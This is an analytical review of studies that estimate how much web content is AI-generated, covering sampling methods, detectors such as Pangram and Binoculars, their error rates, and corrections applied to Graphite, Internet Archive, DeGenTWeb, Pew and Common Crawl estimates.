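Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* took the plateau as a sign that "there appears, for now, to be a limit to machine-generated writing". Graphite hypothesizes that the plateau occurred because publishers found that AI-generated articles do badly in search.

For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025 and ran Surfer on the articles. Surfer classified 14% of them as AI-generated, and only 7% of those in first place. Correcting for its false positives lowers these figures to about 10% and 3%. Among articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, the figure was 18% before correction. Graphite also compared one AI-generated and one human-written page for each search term that had both, and the human-written pages ranked higher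 by a statistically significant margin.

Part of the gap between the AI-generated share of search results (14%) and of new articles (50%) comes from the age of the pages. Search results include articles from before ChatGPT, which are nearly all human-written, and these would keep the AI-generated share low even if Google ranked new AI-generated articles as well as any others.

Ahrefs's own research first contradicted Graphite's and then partly supported it. Ong found almost no correlation (0.011) between a page's AI-generated percentage and its rank. A year later, Law (2026), in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content*, reported that the share of pages with at least 80% AI-generated text rose gradually from 8.4% of first-place results to 11.7% of tenth-place results. Google had indexed 40% of such pages, compared with 49% of pages with little AI-generated text. The largest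 difference was that Google showed pages below 50% AI-generated text to searchers two to three times as often as the rest. Law suspects that the cause is poor quality, but sites that rely heavily on AI may also be newer and less established.

AI-generated articles probably perform worse in search, but neither firm has shown that publishers limited their use of AI for that reason. In an Ahrefs survey of 879 content marketers, 87% said they used AI to create or help create content. Weak search performance also does not explain why the share settled at half rather than falling.

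Another possibility is that publishers kept adopting AI but changed how they used it, so detectors caught less of the output. Graphite did not test its detectors on AI drafts edited by people. It does not know how common such articles are, though it suggested in its first study that they may be more common than fully AI-generated ones.

Detectors differ in how often they flag AI-edited text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested abstracts of academic papers that a Gemini model had polished. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% of the same two groups. If many publishers had switched to writing articles themselves and having a model polish them, Pangram's estimate of the AI-generated share should have risen further above GPTZero's. Graphite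 reports a similar trend for all three detectors, which counts against this version of the explanation.

It is not evidence against the reverse practice, in which a model writes a draft and a person edits it. *Beemo* (2024), a test set that includes AI drafts edited by human experts, showed that detectors were more likely to classify such texts as human-written than texts edited by a model. GPTZero and Pangram could both miss articles written this way, and their curves would then flatten together.

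A slowdown outside search marketing also weakens Graphite's explanation. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) describes slower growth in AI use through 2024 in consumer complaints, corporate press releases, job postings and United Nations press releases. People who file consumer complaints are not trying to rank in search results. Most people willing to use AI may have started by then, though the paper also notes that newer models' text may have become harder to distinguish from human writing.

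The plateau may also be limited to the kind of article that Graphite samples. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of archived pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Some acceleration is compatible with a plateau among new articles, because the pages added to the archive before the plateau contained less AI-generated text than those added since. But a constant AI share of new pages cannot make the archived share accelerate indefinitely. If the acceleration continues, the most likely reasons are that the AI share of other kinds of pages is catching up with that of articles, or that Graphite's detectors are missing more AI-generated text than they used to.

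## The Internet Archive sample of new websites

Graphite's figures cover only pages whose code labels them as articles. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) instead samples new web pages of any kind. The pages come from the Wayback Machine, where the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, keeps public copies of past versions of web pages. The paper estimates that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from zero before ChatGPT's release. Two of the four authors work at the Internet Archive.

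### How the researchers drew the sample

The Wayback Machine keeps an index of every page it has captured, and the researchers sampled addresses from this index. They adapted a method that Garg and colleagues published in 2025, which divides the index into groups by date of first capture, file type, depth within the site and ending of the domain name (such as .com), then draws from each group. A simple random draw would contain too many recent pages, because the Archive captures more of the web every year, and too many pages from popular sites. The procedure had six steps:

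1. The researchers took the index as it stood in May 2025 and kept addresses that the Archive had first captured in 2022 or later.
2. They discarded addresses more than three levels deep within a site, addresses with more than two query parameters (the settings that follow a question mark), and any whose first capture was not a working web page.
3. They sorted the remaining addresses by month of first capture and shuffled each month's list, because the index stores addresses in alphabetical order. They aimed to draw 10,000 a month, with at most one from any host, such as blog.example.com.
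4. They downloaded the oldest snapshot of each address.
5. They ran a program called Trafilatura to extract the main text without menus, headers and footers.
6. They kept the longest paragraph of each page, and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or was not in English.

The paper counts 33 monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025, although that period contains 34 months.

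The "newly published websites" in the headline are therefore single pages that were new to the Archive, each from a different host that may be decades old. This sample counts each host once, whereas Graphite's gives more weight to sites that publish more pages. A developer who trains on a crawl takes in every page, so the AI-generated share of new pages in a crawl could differ a good deal from 35%.

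It is hard to tell whether counting each host once raises or lowers the AI-generated share. Doing so reduces the weight of content farms, which should lower the share. But it also gives small, obscure sites as much weight as large ones, and Visokay and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the growth in AI-generated and AI-edited pages came from domains with few links to well-connected parts of the web.

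### The fully AI-generated share

The researchers scored the paragraphs with Pangram v3, which estimates how much of a text is AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written. They counted a website as fully AI-generated if the AI-generated fraction passed a threshold, which they do not specify in the paper. They show the share of fully AI-generated websites only as a curve on a chart.

The Root Nation news article *Is the Dead Internet Theory becoming a reality?* reports that 35.3% of new websites in May 2025 were made with AI, "and 17.6% of them were fully generated by AI". The article's headline gives 17% of all new websites, so the 17.6% is also a share of all new websites. About half of the 35.3% was therefore fully AI-generated, and the other half, 17.7% of new websites, was AI-assisted. If the 17.6% were instead a share of the 35.3%, about 6% of new websites would be fully AI-generated.

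This is far more AI assistance than the 1.9% Pangram found in Graphite's articles. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of pages in each sample. A small business might write its own description and have a model polish it, while a publisher of search-oriented articles has more reason to generate whole texts. The two studies may also have used different versions of Pangram or different rules for what counts as assisted.

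### Testing four detectors

Before choosing Pangram v3, Dolezal and colleagues compared it with Binoculars, the open classifier Desklib, and DivEye, which measures how much the predictability of a text varies from word to word. They tested all four detectors on texts of different lengths, on the same texts with and without the HTML code of a web page, and on texts from different models and in different languages.

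| Test | Binoculars | Desklib | DivEye | Pangram v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 words | caught 61.6% of AI texts, wrongly flagged 35% of human texts | separated the two groups, by a small margin | separated them poorly | separated the two groups, by a small margin |
| Over 50 words | near-perfect | near-perfect | weaker than the others | near-perfect |
| Text inside HTML | detection fell from 100% to 88.6% | scores barely moved | scores shifted completely | no change |
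| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Claude hardest to detect | Gemini slightly harder | Gemini hardest | consistent |
| Five OpenAI models, from davinci-002 to GPT-4o | consistent | consistent | uneven | missed the two oldest |
| Five languages | separated four, at different thresholds | fully separated English and Spanish | fully separated only English | separated all five |

Length mattered most for Binoculars. On texts of 11 to 50 words, it caught 96.6% of AI texts but wrongly flagged 17.9% of human ones. The 100-word minimum in the main study avoids this problem. The HTML test used the same GPT-4o texts with and without HTML code. Adding the code raised the average Binoculars score from 0.745 to 0.823, closer to the range for human writing, and lowered the detector's performance by 11.4 percentage points.

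Desklib was the closest competitor, and it was better than Pangram v3 at detecting text from old models. The researchers preferred Pangram v3 because it did better on HTML and on languages other than English, which they considered more important for a multilingual web corpus. Neither advantage matters much for their main result, because they extracted the text from the HTML before scoring it and dropped all non-English text. Pangram v3's separate category for AI-assisted text was a better reason to choose it. A research grant from Pangram paid for the scoring, but the researchers applied for it only after choosing the detector.

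The test of text length was also small, with 20 AI-generated and 20 human-written texts in each length group. A detector that makes no errors on 20 human texts could still have a false-positive rate of up to 14%. Even with no errors on 200 human texts, the rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The results therefore support choosing Pangram v3 over Binoculars but do not establish Pangram's error rates on web pages.

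Pangram v3 missed text from two models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, which continue a given text instead of following instructions. The researchers were not concerned, since people mostly used such models through APIs and developers discouraged their use soon after ChatGPT appeared. But the first samples date from just before ChatGPT, when such models were more common, so the finding that none of the new websites contained AI text at that time may partly reflect the detector's failure to recognize text from these models.

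### Errors that the 35% does not account for

Dolezal and colleagues report the share that Pangram v3 flagged without correcting it for errors. Visokay and colleagues combine several detectors and estimate false positives separately for each detector, language, domain ending, text length and position in the web's network of links.

False positives probably had little effect on the estimate. The share of flagged websites was about zero in the samples from August to November 2022, when almost any flag would have been an error. Even correcting for the 1.8% false-positive rate that Graphite measured for Pangram would lower the estimate by only about one percentage point.

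Missed texts are a bigger concern, especially human-written texts edited by a model. In the test by Karr and colleagues, Pangram caught only 64% to 80% of AI-polished abstracts. If it caught AI-assisted websites at the same rate, they would make up 22% to 28% of new websites instead of 17.7%, and the total would rise to between 40% and 45%. Web pages differ from abstracts, so these figures only roughly indicate how much correcting for missed texts could matter.

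The publication date of each page is also uncertain, because the researchers used the date when the Wayback Machine first captured it. A page from 2015 that the Archive first found in May 2025 would count as new in May 2025. Old pages like this are nearly all human-written, so they lower the estimate. If a fifth of the May 2025 sample dated from before ChatGPT, the AI share of the remaining pages would be about 44%. Some old pages could also raise the estimate, if their owners rewrote them with AI before the first capture. Using the oldest snapshot limits this problem by excluding later rewriting.

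Judging a page by its longest paragraph saves money and avoids menus and other fragments, but it ignores the rest of the page. A page with a human-written introduction and an AI-generated product description counts as whichever is longer. These errors may roughly cancel out across thousands of pages. The 100-word minimum is more likely to bias the sample, because it removes every page that consists of short paragraphs and lists. Chatbots often write in that format, so the sample may leave out more AI-generated pages than human-written ones.

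It is unclear how many pages remained after these filters. The paper gives the monthly target of 10,000 addresses but not the number of paragraphs the researchers scored. If only 1,000 pages remained in a month, the margin of error on a share of 35% would be about three points either way. The published curves are smoothed, which hides such fluctuations.

The Pew Research Center describes its own estimate, 35% of dated pages from after ChatGPT's release, as broadly in line with this study. The two figures cover different periods, however, so the match is less reassuring than it looks. The Internet Archive figure is for pages that were new in about May 2025, while Pew's is for all pages in its crawl dated December 2022 to July 2026. If the AI-generated share of new websites rose in a straight line from zero to 35% between December 2022 and May 2025, it averaged only about 18% over that period.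 Pew's figure could still reach 35% if its pages were mostly recent, if the share kept rising after May 2025, or if pages with a publication date contain more AI text than others.

Later data may help settle the question. Maty Bohacek, one of the researchers, said the team was working with the Internet Archive on a tool to keep measuring the AI share over time, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

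### Similarity, tone and accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues also compared the AI pages with the others, which gives some idea of what a developer would be adding to a training corpus. They argue that their 35% figure makes model collapse a practical risk rather than a theoretical one, but it measures the share of new pages, not of the training corpus.

To measure diversity of meaning, the study used a small model that converts each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity between two texts is 1 when their lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Pairs of AI-generated or AI-assisted pages had an average similarity of 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 among the other pages. Both values are very low, so two random AI pages still have little in common. Months with more AI text also had higher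 average similarity across all pages (a correlation of 0.47).

The difference in tone was much larger. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI pages had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, which was 107% higher than the 0.34 average for the others. The researchers scored only the first 500 characters of each text, using a classifier trained on tweets. The share of positive pages also rose with the share of AI text (correlation of 0.56).

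Neither comparison shows that AI caused the difference. The researchers did not match pages by subject, and companies advertising their products may write more cheerfully and adopt AI sooner than people who write about politics or illness. The monthly correlations are also weak evidence because the AI share rose almost throughout the period, so anything else that rose over the same years would correlate with it, even if the two were unrelated.

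Two other measures showed no significant change as AI text spread. Writing style did not become significantly more uniform, judging by how many three-character sequences pairs of pages shared (the correlation was 0.24, with a 17% probability of a result at least that strong by chance). Pages also did not become significantly more repetitive, judging by how far a standard compression program could shrink them. These results suggest that adding new web pages to a training corpus narrows its range of subjects and tones more than it degrades the text itself, but the style measure is crude and would miss many habits of phrasing.

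The result on factual accuracy is the weakest. GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five checkable claims from each selected page, and 50 people looked for evidence for or against them. The researchers counted only claims that the evidence clearly refuted. The share of refuted claims did not rise significantly with the share of AI text (a correlation of −0.19). But each person checked claims from five articles, so the test covered only about 250 websites, as The Decoder points out.

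That is fewer than eight websites a month, or at most about 38 claims. If a tenth of all claims were false, chance would typically move the monthly figure by about five percentage points up or down, enough to hide a substantial rise in errors. Vague claims did not count. Jonas Dolezal, the first author, told the news site 404 Media that AI could still be increasing the number of claims that nobody can check.

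## Counting websites made mostly of AI-generated text

Dolezal and colleagues judged each website by one paragraph. DeGenTWeb, a system that He and Govindan built with Calvin Ardi and Harsha Madhyastha, scores 15 pages from each site and gives the site one label. It looks for AI-dominant sites, where language models wrote most or all of the informational prose with little human input. AI-dominant sites make up 20.9% of those that first appear in the researchers' Common Crawl sample between January and July 2026. The researchers call this a lower bound because their detector fails on text from the newest models.

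### From page scores to a site label

DeGenTWeb extracts the main text of a site's pages with Trafilatura, as Dolezal and colleagues did. It keeps only English pages of at least 200 tokens, because its detector, Binoculars, is unreliable on short texts. It then removes pages that fail the quality filter of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Finally, it drops any page that shares more than half of its text with other pages on the same site.

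The Dolma filter uses simple rules to separate prose from menus, lists and junk. It deletes lines that do not end in punctuation, then rejects a page if fewer than 50 words remain, if more than 30% of the lines are duplicates, if more than 90% start with a bullet point, or if the page contains fewer than two of eight common words such as "the" and "of". Dolma's developers also discard pages that lose more than half of their lines in the first step. He and Govindan left this rule out because menus and footers would have caused it to reject many valid pages. Developers choose training text with rules like these, so the surviving pages resemble a pretraining corpus more than a raw crawl does, although the filters can also change the AI share.

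The table shows the share of 50 million Common Crawl pages that remained after each filter, and the system's error rates on test sites with the filters up to that point applied. The researchers repeated each test on 30 random splits of the sites and reported the 90th percentile, so the typical error was somewhat lower.

| Filter, in order | Pages remaining | Human sites wrongly flagged | AI sites missed |
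|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 92.1% | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| At least 200 tokens | 32.0% | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| Dolma rules | 27.1% | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| At most half duplicated | 20.7% | 0.12% | 1.5% |

The length rule removes by far the most pages, partly because Common Crawl saves pages without running their code, so a page that loads its text through a script looks almost empty in the archive. The Dolma rules improve accuracy more per page removed. They remove about 15% of the pages that reach them and cut the share of sites missed from 6.0% to 1.4%.

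Binoculars then scores 15 of the remaining pages, with lower scores meaning more machine-like text. DeGenTWeb summarizes the 15 scores as nine deciles, the values below which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the scores fall. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the deciles with a cut-off. It learns the nine weights and the cut-off from sites of known origin. Because it has only these ten numbers to learn, it needs little training data. It missed 1.9% of AI sites after training on ten of them and 1.5% after training on 400.

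### Why 15 pages work better than one

A single page is weak evidence of whether a site is mostly AI-generated. On a selection of test sites, the best Binoculars threshold correctly classified only 87% of the pages on AI sites. When the researchers trained their classifier on one page per site, it missed 15.2% of AI sites and wrongly flagged 0.70% of human ones. With 15 pages per site, those rates fell to 1.5% and 0.12%.

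Pooling works because the detector scores most of a site's pages correctly. Suppose each page on an AI site independently had an 87% chance of a correct verdict. A majority vote would then be wrong for about 1.8% of sites with five pages and about 0.02% with 15. DeGenTWeb does not take a vote, so the comparison is rough, but its actual miss rate of 1.5% is nearly 70 times the 15-page figure. Its error rates fell steeply up to five pages and improved little after that. Pages on one site share a template and often an author, so the detector tends to get them wrong together, and adding more pages helps little.

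The false positives fit this explanation. He and Govindan examined 103 sites that the system had flagged even though all of their archived pages predate ChatGPT. Templated text, such as car dealers' inventories and descriptions of medical procedures, caused 71 of the errors. Another 21 sites contained formulaic prose, such as scripture and software documentation, and the remaining 11 should not have passed the filters. Language models are trained on a great deal of templated and formulaic text and can predict it easily, so Binoculars misclassifies page after page of it as machine-written.

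### The test sites and their limits

The researchers had to make their own AI-dominant sites for training and testing. They started with 10,000 sites that Common Crawl archived in October 2014. For 1,172 of these, a language model described each page in 50 to 100 words, and the same model, seeing only the description, wrote new main text for the old layout. They used eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also made 84 sites with the commercial AI website builders Wix and B12, which they kept out of training to test the system on unfamiliar sites. It missed about one site from each builder.

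On a further 328 sites, a model rewrote the original text of each page. The researchers treated this as AI assistance and counted the pages as human, and DeGenTWeb flagged only one to three of these sites in each trial. DeGenTWeb's definition of AI-generated text is therefore narrower than the one behind Dolezal and colleagues' 35%, which includes AI-assisted pages.

Sites made this way are easier to classify than real ones because nobody edited the AI text and no site mixed AI pages with human ones. The human sites are also all from 2014, so the false-positive rate of 0.12% is weak evidence of how the system handles the search-oriented marketing prose that people wrote in later years. An earlier version of the project did worse on real sites than on its test set. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) reported perfect accuracy on 120 test sites,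 but its system also flagged 16 of 1,315 real sites (1.2%) that Common Crawl had crawled only before ChatGPT's release.

The researchers have since improved their filters, and false positives have little effect on the estimate at its current level. Even if the system wrongly flagged 2% of human sites, the Rogan-Gladen correction would lower the estimate only from 20.9% to about 19.6%.

### What the system found

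DeGenTWeb labelled 7.3% of 117,069 sites from Common Crawl crawls between January 2020 and July 2026 as AI-dominant. Newer sites were much more likely to get the label. The researchers dated each site by its earliest page in their sample. The AI-dominant share was 2.0% among sites from the second half of 2022 and 25.0% among those from the first half of 2025. It dipped in the second half of 2025 and was 20.9% in early 2026. The 20.9% covers only sites dated to early 2026, while the 7.3% covers old and new sites together.

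Detector error is only part of the 2.0%. A site that Common Crawl first captured in September 2022 may have filled up with AI text in later years, and the sample could include those later pages.

The researchers also searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles between February and August 2025. Of the 18,169 sites in the top 20 results that had enough usable pages, 13.6% were AI-dominant. For 44% of searches, at least one AI-dominant site appeared in the top ten. The median rank of these sites was 12, against 11 for the others. At least for Bing and how-to queries, this small difference counts against Graphite's suggestion that publishers stopped expanding their use of AI because AI articles do badly in search.

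Two-thirds of the AI-dominant sites in the Bing results had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some had been repurposed. HackySackGame.com, for example, was a parked domain in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries. Others switched to AI text while they were active. On 883 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, Binoculars flagged 5.4% of the earlier pages and 65.3% of the later ones as AI-generated. A developer who favoured old domains to avoid AI text would still include these sites.

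Sites that switched also publish faster. Among sites that were active every year from 2020 to 2022, the median AI-dominant site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before it. For other sites, the median was 0.7 times as many. One group of 18 sites with a single advertising account has more than 290,000 posts, but 18 personal blogs would add just as much to a count of sites. The AI share of pages, which matters more to a developer, could therefore be well above the AI share of sites.

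### Why the shares are lower bounds

DeGenTWeb missed all 67 new Wix sites. The researchers also tested it on sites they made with nine models from 2026, seven sites per model. It missed every site by five of the models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, 86% of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5, and between 0% and 29% of those by MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Seven sites are too few for a precise rate, but 35 misses out of 35 for those five models leave little doubt that the system usually misses their sites. Among the other open detectors, L2D did best on the new Wix sites, but it still missed 43% of them and costs about six times as much to run as DeGenTWeb.

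The likely cause is the age of the two models behind Binoculars, Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, which both date from 2023. Hans and colleagues found them to be the best pair, and *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) used the same pair to look for AI text. As newer models choose words that Falcon would not have predicted, their writing starts to look as surprising as a person's.

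He and Govindan suspect that newer models also explain the dip after early 2025. They caution that only 2,839 sites date from 2026, but a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, too small to explain a four-point drop. If the true share had stayed at 25%, the system would have reported 20.9% if it missed about another one in six AI sites. If it missed half of the AI sites, the true share would be about 42%.

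But models from 2026 can hardly have caused a dip that began in 2025. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, is a more plausible cause. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They trained detectors on each company's earlier models, set them to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts, and tested them on the next model. For 18 of 20 new models, the detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. So detection may fail suddenly with certain releases rather than decline gradually. The evidence about GPT-5 is indirect, because these detectors were trained classifiers. Binoculars missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every model, including the models from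 2023.

The site label also leaves out partial use of AI. He and Govindan compared older and newer pages on 34,172 sites that had at least four of each. On 14% of the sites, at least three-quarters of the newer pages had lower Binoculars scores than three-quarters of the older ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of the sites met that condition. A new template could also lower a site's scores, so some of the 14% may not have started using AI.

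### What a better detector would cost

Pangram recognized all the new Wix posts in the researchers' test, but checking 1,320 pages cost about $100. At that price, classifying 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars on a rented GPU.

Estimating a share requires fewer sites. Running Pangram on 15 pages from each of the 2,839 sites from 2026 would cost about $3,200 at the same price, or $16,000 at the rate Desai and colleagues give for Pangram 4.1. That would have been a cheap way to find out how much of the dip was real.

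Commercial detectors can also miss text from new models. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2 on 400 rewritten abstracts per model. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. When Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that its detector had recently labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. The company retired version 3.3.2 in September 2026. Its successor, Pangram 4, catches 99.66% of AI texts in the company's own benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. Anyone tracking the AI share over several years therefore has to rescore the old samples whenever the detector changes, or the update will look like a change in the web's AI share.

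### The sites that could not be classified

DeGenTWeb labels a site only if it has at least 15 usable pages, so it cannot label a plumber's five-page website or a shop whose product descriptions are 40 words long. It could classify 117,069 of the 1,297,346 sites sampled from Common Crawl (9%) and 31% of the sites in the Bing results.

The shares are lower bounds only for sites with plenty of English prose. AI-dominant sites publish quickly, which makes them more likely to reach 15 pages, so the 15-page rule probably overrepresents them. The share among all new sites depends mostly on the unclassified ones. Assuming the same 9% of new sites were classifiable, the overall share would be about 11% if 10% of the unclassified sites were AI-dominant, and about 29% if 30% were.

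Dolezal and colleagues' sample, which needed only one long paragraph per site, gives some sign of the direction. About 17.6% of its new websites were fully AI-generated in May 2025, compared with DeGenTWeb's 25.0% for the first half of that year, even though Dolezal and colleagues used Pangram, the stronger detector. The samples also differ in other ways. For example, theirs included new pages on old sites.

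Requiring fewer than fifteen pages per site would bring in many more sites with little loss of accuracy, since error rates had nearly levelled off at five pages. Even one page per site could be enough to estimate the AI-generated share, because the Rogan-Gladen correction can adjust for a miss rate of 15.2% and a false-positive rate of 0.70%, provided those rates also hold for small sites. Excluding sites with fewer than fifteen pages is justified mainly when the aim is to identify individual AI sites, for example to block them from a crawl.

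## Two estimates from Common Crawl in 2026

DeGenTWeb could label only 9% of the sites in its sample, because most had too few usable pages. Two studies from 2026 score individual pages instead, which lets them cover far more of the web. Both run Open Pangram, the free version of Pangram's detector, on pages from Common Crawl, but their results differ widely. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated that in August 2026, 24% of pages in all languages and 33% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text.

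### Pew's random sample

Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 in all. They used Common Crawl's plain-text version of each page, which leaves out the code but keeps nearly all the visible words, including menus, cookie notices and footers.

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Open Pangram. The detector gives each text a score from 0 (entirely human-written) to 1 (entirely AI-generated), with AI-edited texts in between. Pangram trained it on 60,000 texts of at most 1,024 tokens. The AI-generated and AI-edited texts came from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all models from 2025.

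Pew counted a page if it scored 0.2 or more. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* puts the boundary between human and AI-edited text at 0.16 and the boundary between AI-edited and AI-generated text at 0.63, so Pew's 10% includes pages that a model only edited.

The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) gives the July figure as 9.6%, with a margin of error of ±0.6 points from a sample of 10,000 pages. Before ChatGPT's release the share was about 1%, which Pew attributes to false positives. On .com pages the share rose from 1.6% in the first half of 2023 to 5.5% in the first half of 2025 and 9.4% in 2026. Annual growth on those pages therefore doubled, from about 1.9 to 3.9 points.

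The 35% estimate for pages published after ChatGPT's release is much less certain, because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code. The July sample therefore has 1,000 to 1,500 dated pages, and some of those are older than ChatGPT. If half were published after its release, the estimate comes from 500 to 750 pages and has a margin of error of about four points either way. If only three in ten were, the margin is about five points.

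Dated pages may not resemble the rest, which is a larger problem than sampling error. Homepages, product listings and forum threads are less likely to carry a date than blog posts and news articles. If half of the dated pages are recent, they account for only 175 to 260 of the roughly 960 pages that Pew flagged. Most of the AI text in the sample is therefore on pages whose age Pew could not determine.

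### Pew's check against a commercial detector

Bestvater and colleagues also ran 62,370 pages from seven crawls through Pangram 3.3, a commercial version. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but when nearly all pages are human-written, two detectors will agree on most of them even if each flags a small share of pages at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

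Pew reports a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. With 96% observed agreement, that implies a chance agreement of about 90%, which is what two detectors would reach if each flagged about 5.4% of pages at random. If each did flag 5.4%, the 4% of pages they disagreed on would split evenly, with 2% flagged only by Open Pangram and 2% only by Pangram 3.3, and both would have flagged another 3.4%. Pangram 3.3 would then have flagged only about 63% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

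The totals still matched because the errors in each direction cancelled out. Pew chose the 0.2 cut-off to make Open Pangram's results closely match those of Pangram 3.3, so the similar totals are weak evidence that either is right. The rise over time is better supported, because a single cut-off could not make the two detectors agree on a trend across several years. Pangram 3.3 also flagged almost nothing in crawls from before ChatGPT, so false positives cannot explain the later growth in its counts.

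### Sampling pages by link rank

A simple random sample contains few pages from small groups. Pew's samples from 2026 included 669 .gov pages, of which only about five showed signs of AI authorship. Visokay and colleagues designed their sample to avoid this problem. They sorted domains by PageRank, which scores a domain by the number and importance of the domains linking to it. A domain's score can be read as the share of time someone clicking links at random would spend there.

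They split the ranking into six tiers. The top tier is the highest-ranked 0.001% of domains, about 900 in each crawl, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The two lowest tiers together hold 99% of domains, such as a Louisville dog-walking service and a German hair salon. They sampled 20,000 domains from each crawl, taking every domain in the top tier and a random selection from each of the others. They then drew random pages within each domain. The sample has 5.1 million pages from 505,974 domains in 71 crawls, from January 2019 to August 2026. Each page had at least 500 characters of main text after they removed menus and footers with Trafilatura.

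This design deliberately oversamples pages from well-linked sites. Among English-only pages from before 2022, for example, the top tier supplied 19% of the sample but holds only about 4% of eligible pages. The researchers correct for this by reweighting.

### From flags to an estimate

Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on every page containing English. They measured false positives on the 30 crawls from before 2022. Open Pangram's false-positive rate was 4.5% on English-only pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones. Among English-only pages, the rate was 7.9% in the top tier and 2.5% in the second-lowest. It was 5.9% for pages of at least 1,800 characters and 2.2% for those of 900 to 1,800 characters. The researchers therefore let the false-positive rate vary with language, length, tier and domain ending.

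The researchers estimated each detector's sensitivity from labelled test sets, and it varied widely between sets. Open Pangram detected between 66% and 100% of the English texts with AI involvement, and Binoculars between 36% and 73%. The researchers included this variation in the uncertainty of their estimate instead of pooling all the texts into one sensitivity figure.

The Rogan-Gladen correction handles only one detector. For two, Visokay and colleagues used a mixture equation. Any pattern of flags on a page can arise in two ways, from an AI page or from a human page:

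P(flags) = prevalence × P(flags on an AI page) + (1 − prevalence) × P(flags on a human page)

If the detectors' errors are independent, the probability of a pattern is the product of the detectors' individual probabilities. For pages that both detectors flag, with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, the equation becomes

P(both flag) = prevalence × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − prevalence) × f₁ × f₂

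The table shows the predictions for 1,000 English-only pages, 300 of which contain AI text. They are based on the detectors' sensitivities on RAID (0.72 for Open Pangram and 0.73 for Binoculars) and their false-positive rates on old English-only pages (4.5% and 3.0%).

| Pattern | Pages | Of which AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the page | 159 | 158 | 99% |
| Only Open Pangram flags it | 89 | 58 | 66% |
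| Only Binoculars flags it | 81 | 61 | 75% |
| Neither flags it | 671 | 23 | 3% |

A statistical procedure can also work backward from the number of pages showing each pattern to find the prevalence and error rates that make those counts most likely. Two good detectors would check each other this way, because a page that both flag is almost certainly AI-generated.

The researchers estimated a separate prevalence for each type of page, such as long English-only .com pages in the lowest tier. Their sample contains 394 such types. To avoid noisy estimates for rare ones, they assumed that the log-odds of AI text (the logarithm of the ratio of AI pages to human pages) are a sum:

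log-odds = baseline + tier effect + domain effect + length effect + language effect + trend over time

Finally, they weighted each type by its number of pages in the whole crawl:

overall share = sum of (pages of each type × prevalence of that type) ÷ total pages

The resulting estimate for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range.

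### Growth and differences between pages

The share grew much faster from January 2025 to August 2026 than from February 2023 to January 2025. Pages in English drove most of the acceleration.

| Language of page | Growth to January 2025, points a year | Growth since, points a year | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 6.7 | 10.8 | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 2.7 | 9.2 | 20.2% |
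| No English | 3.7 | 4.8 | 17.0% |
| All pages | 4.6 | 8.1 | 23.6% |

The sudden rise on bilingual pages should be treated with caution because Open Pangram makes by far the most false positives there. A change in the templates of multilingual sites could look like a surge in AI text. The English-only figures are more reliable, and growth also sped up in Pew's .com series.

Both studies found the most AI text on .com pages and the least on .edu and .gov pages.

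| Domain ending | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages in 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
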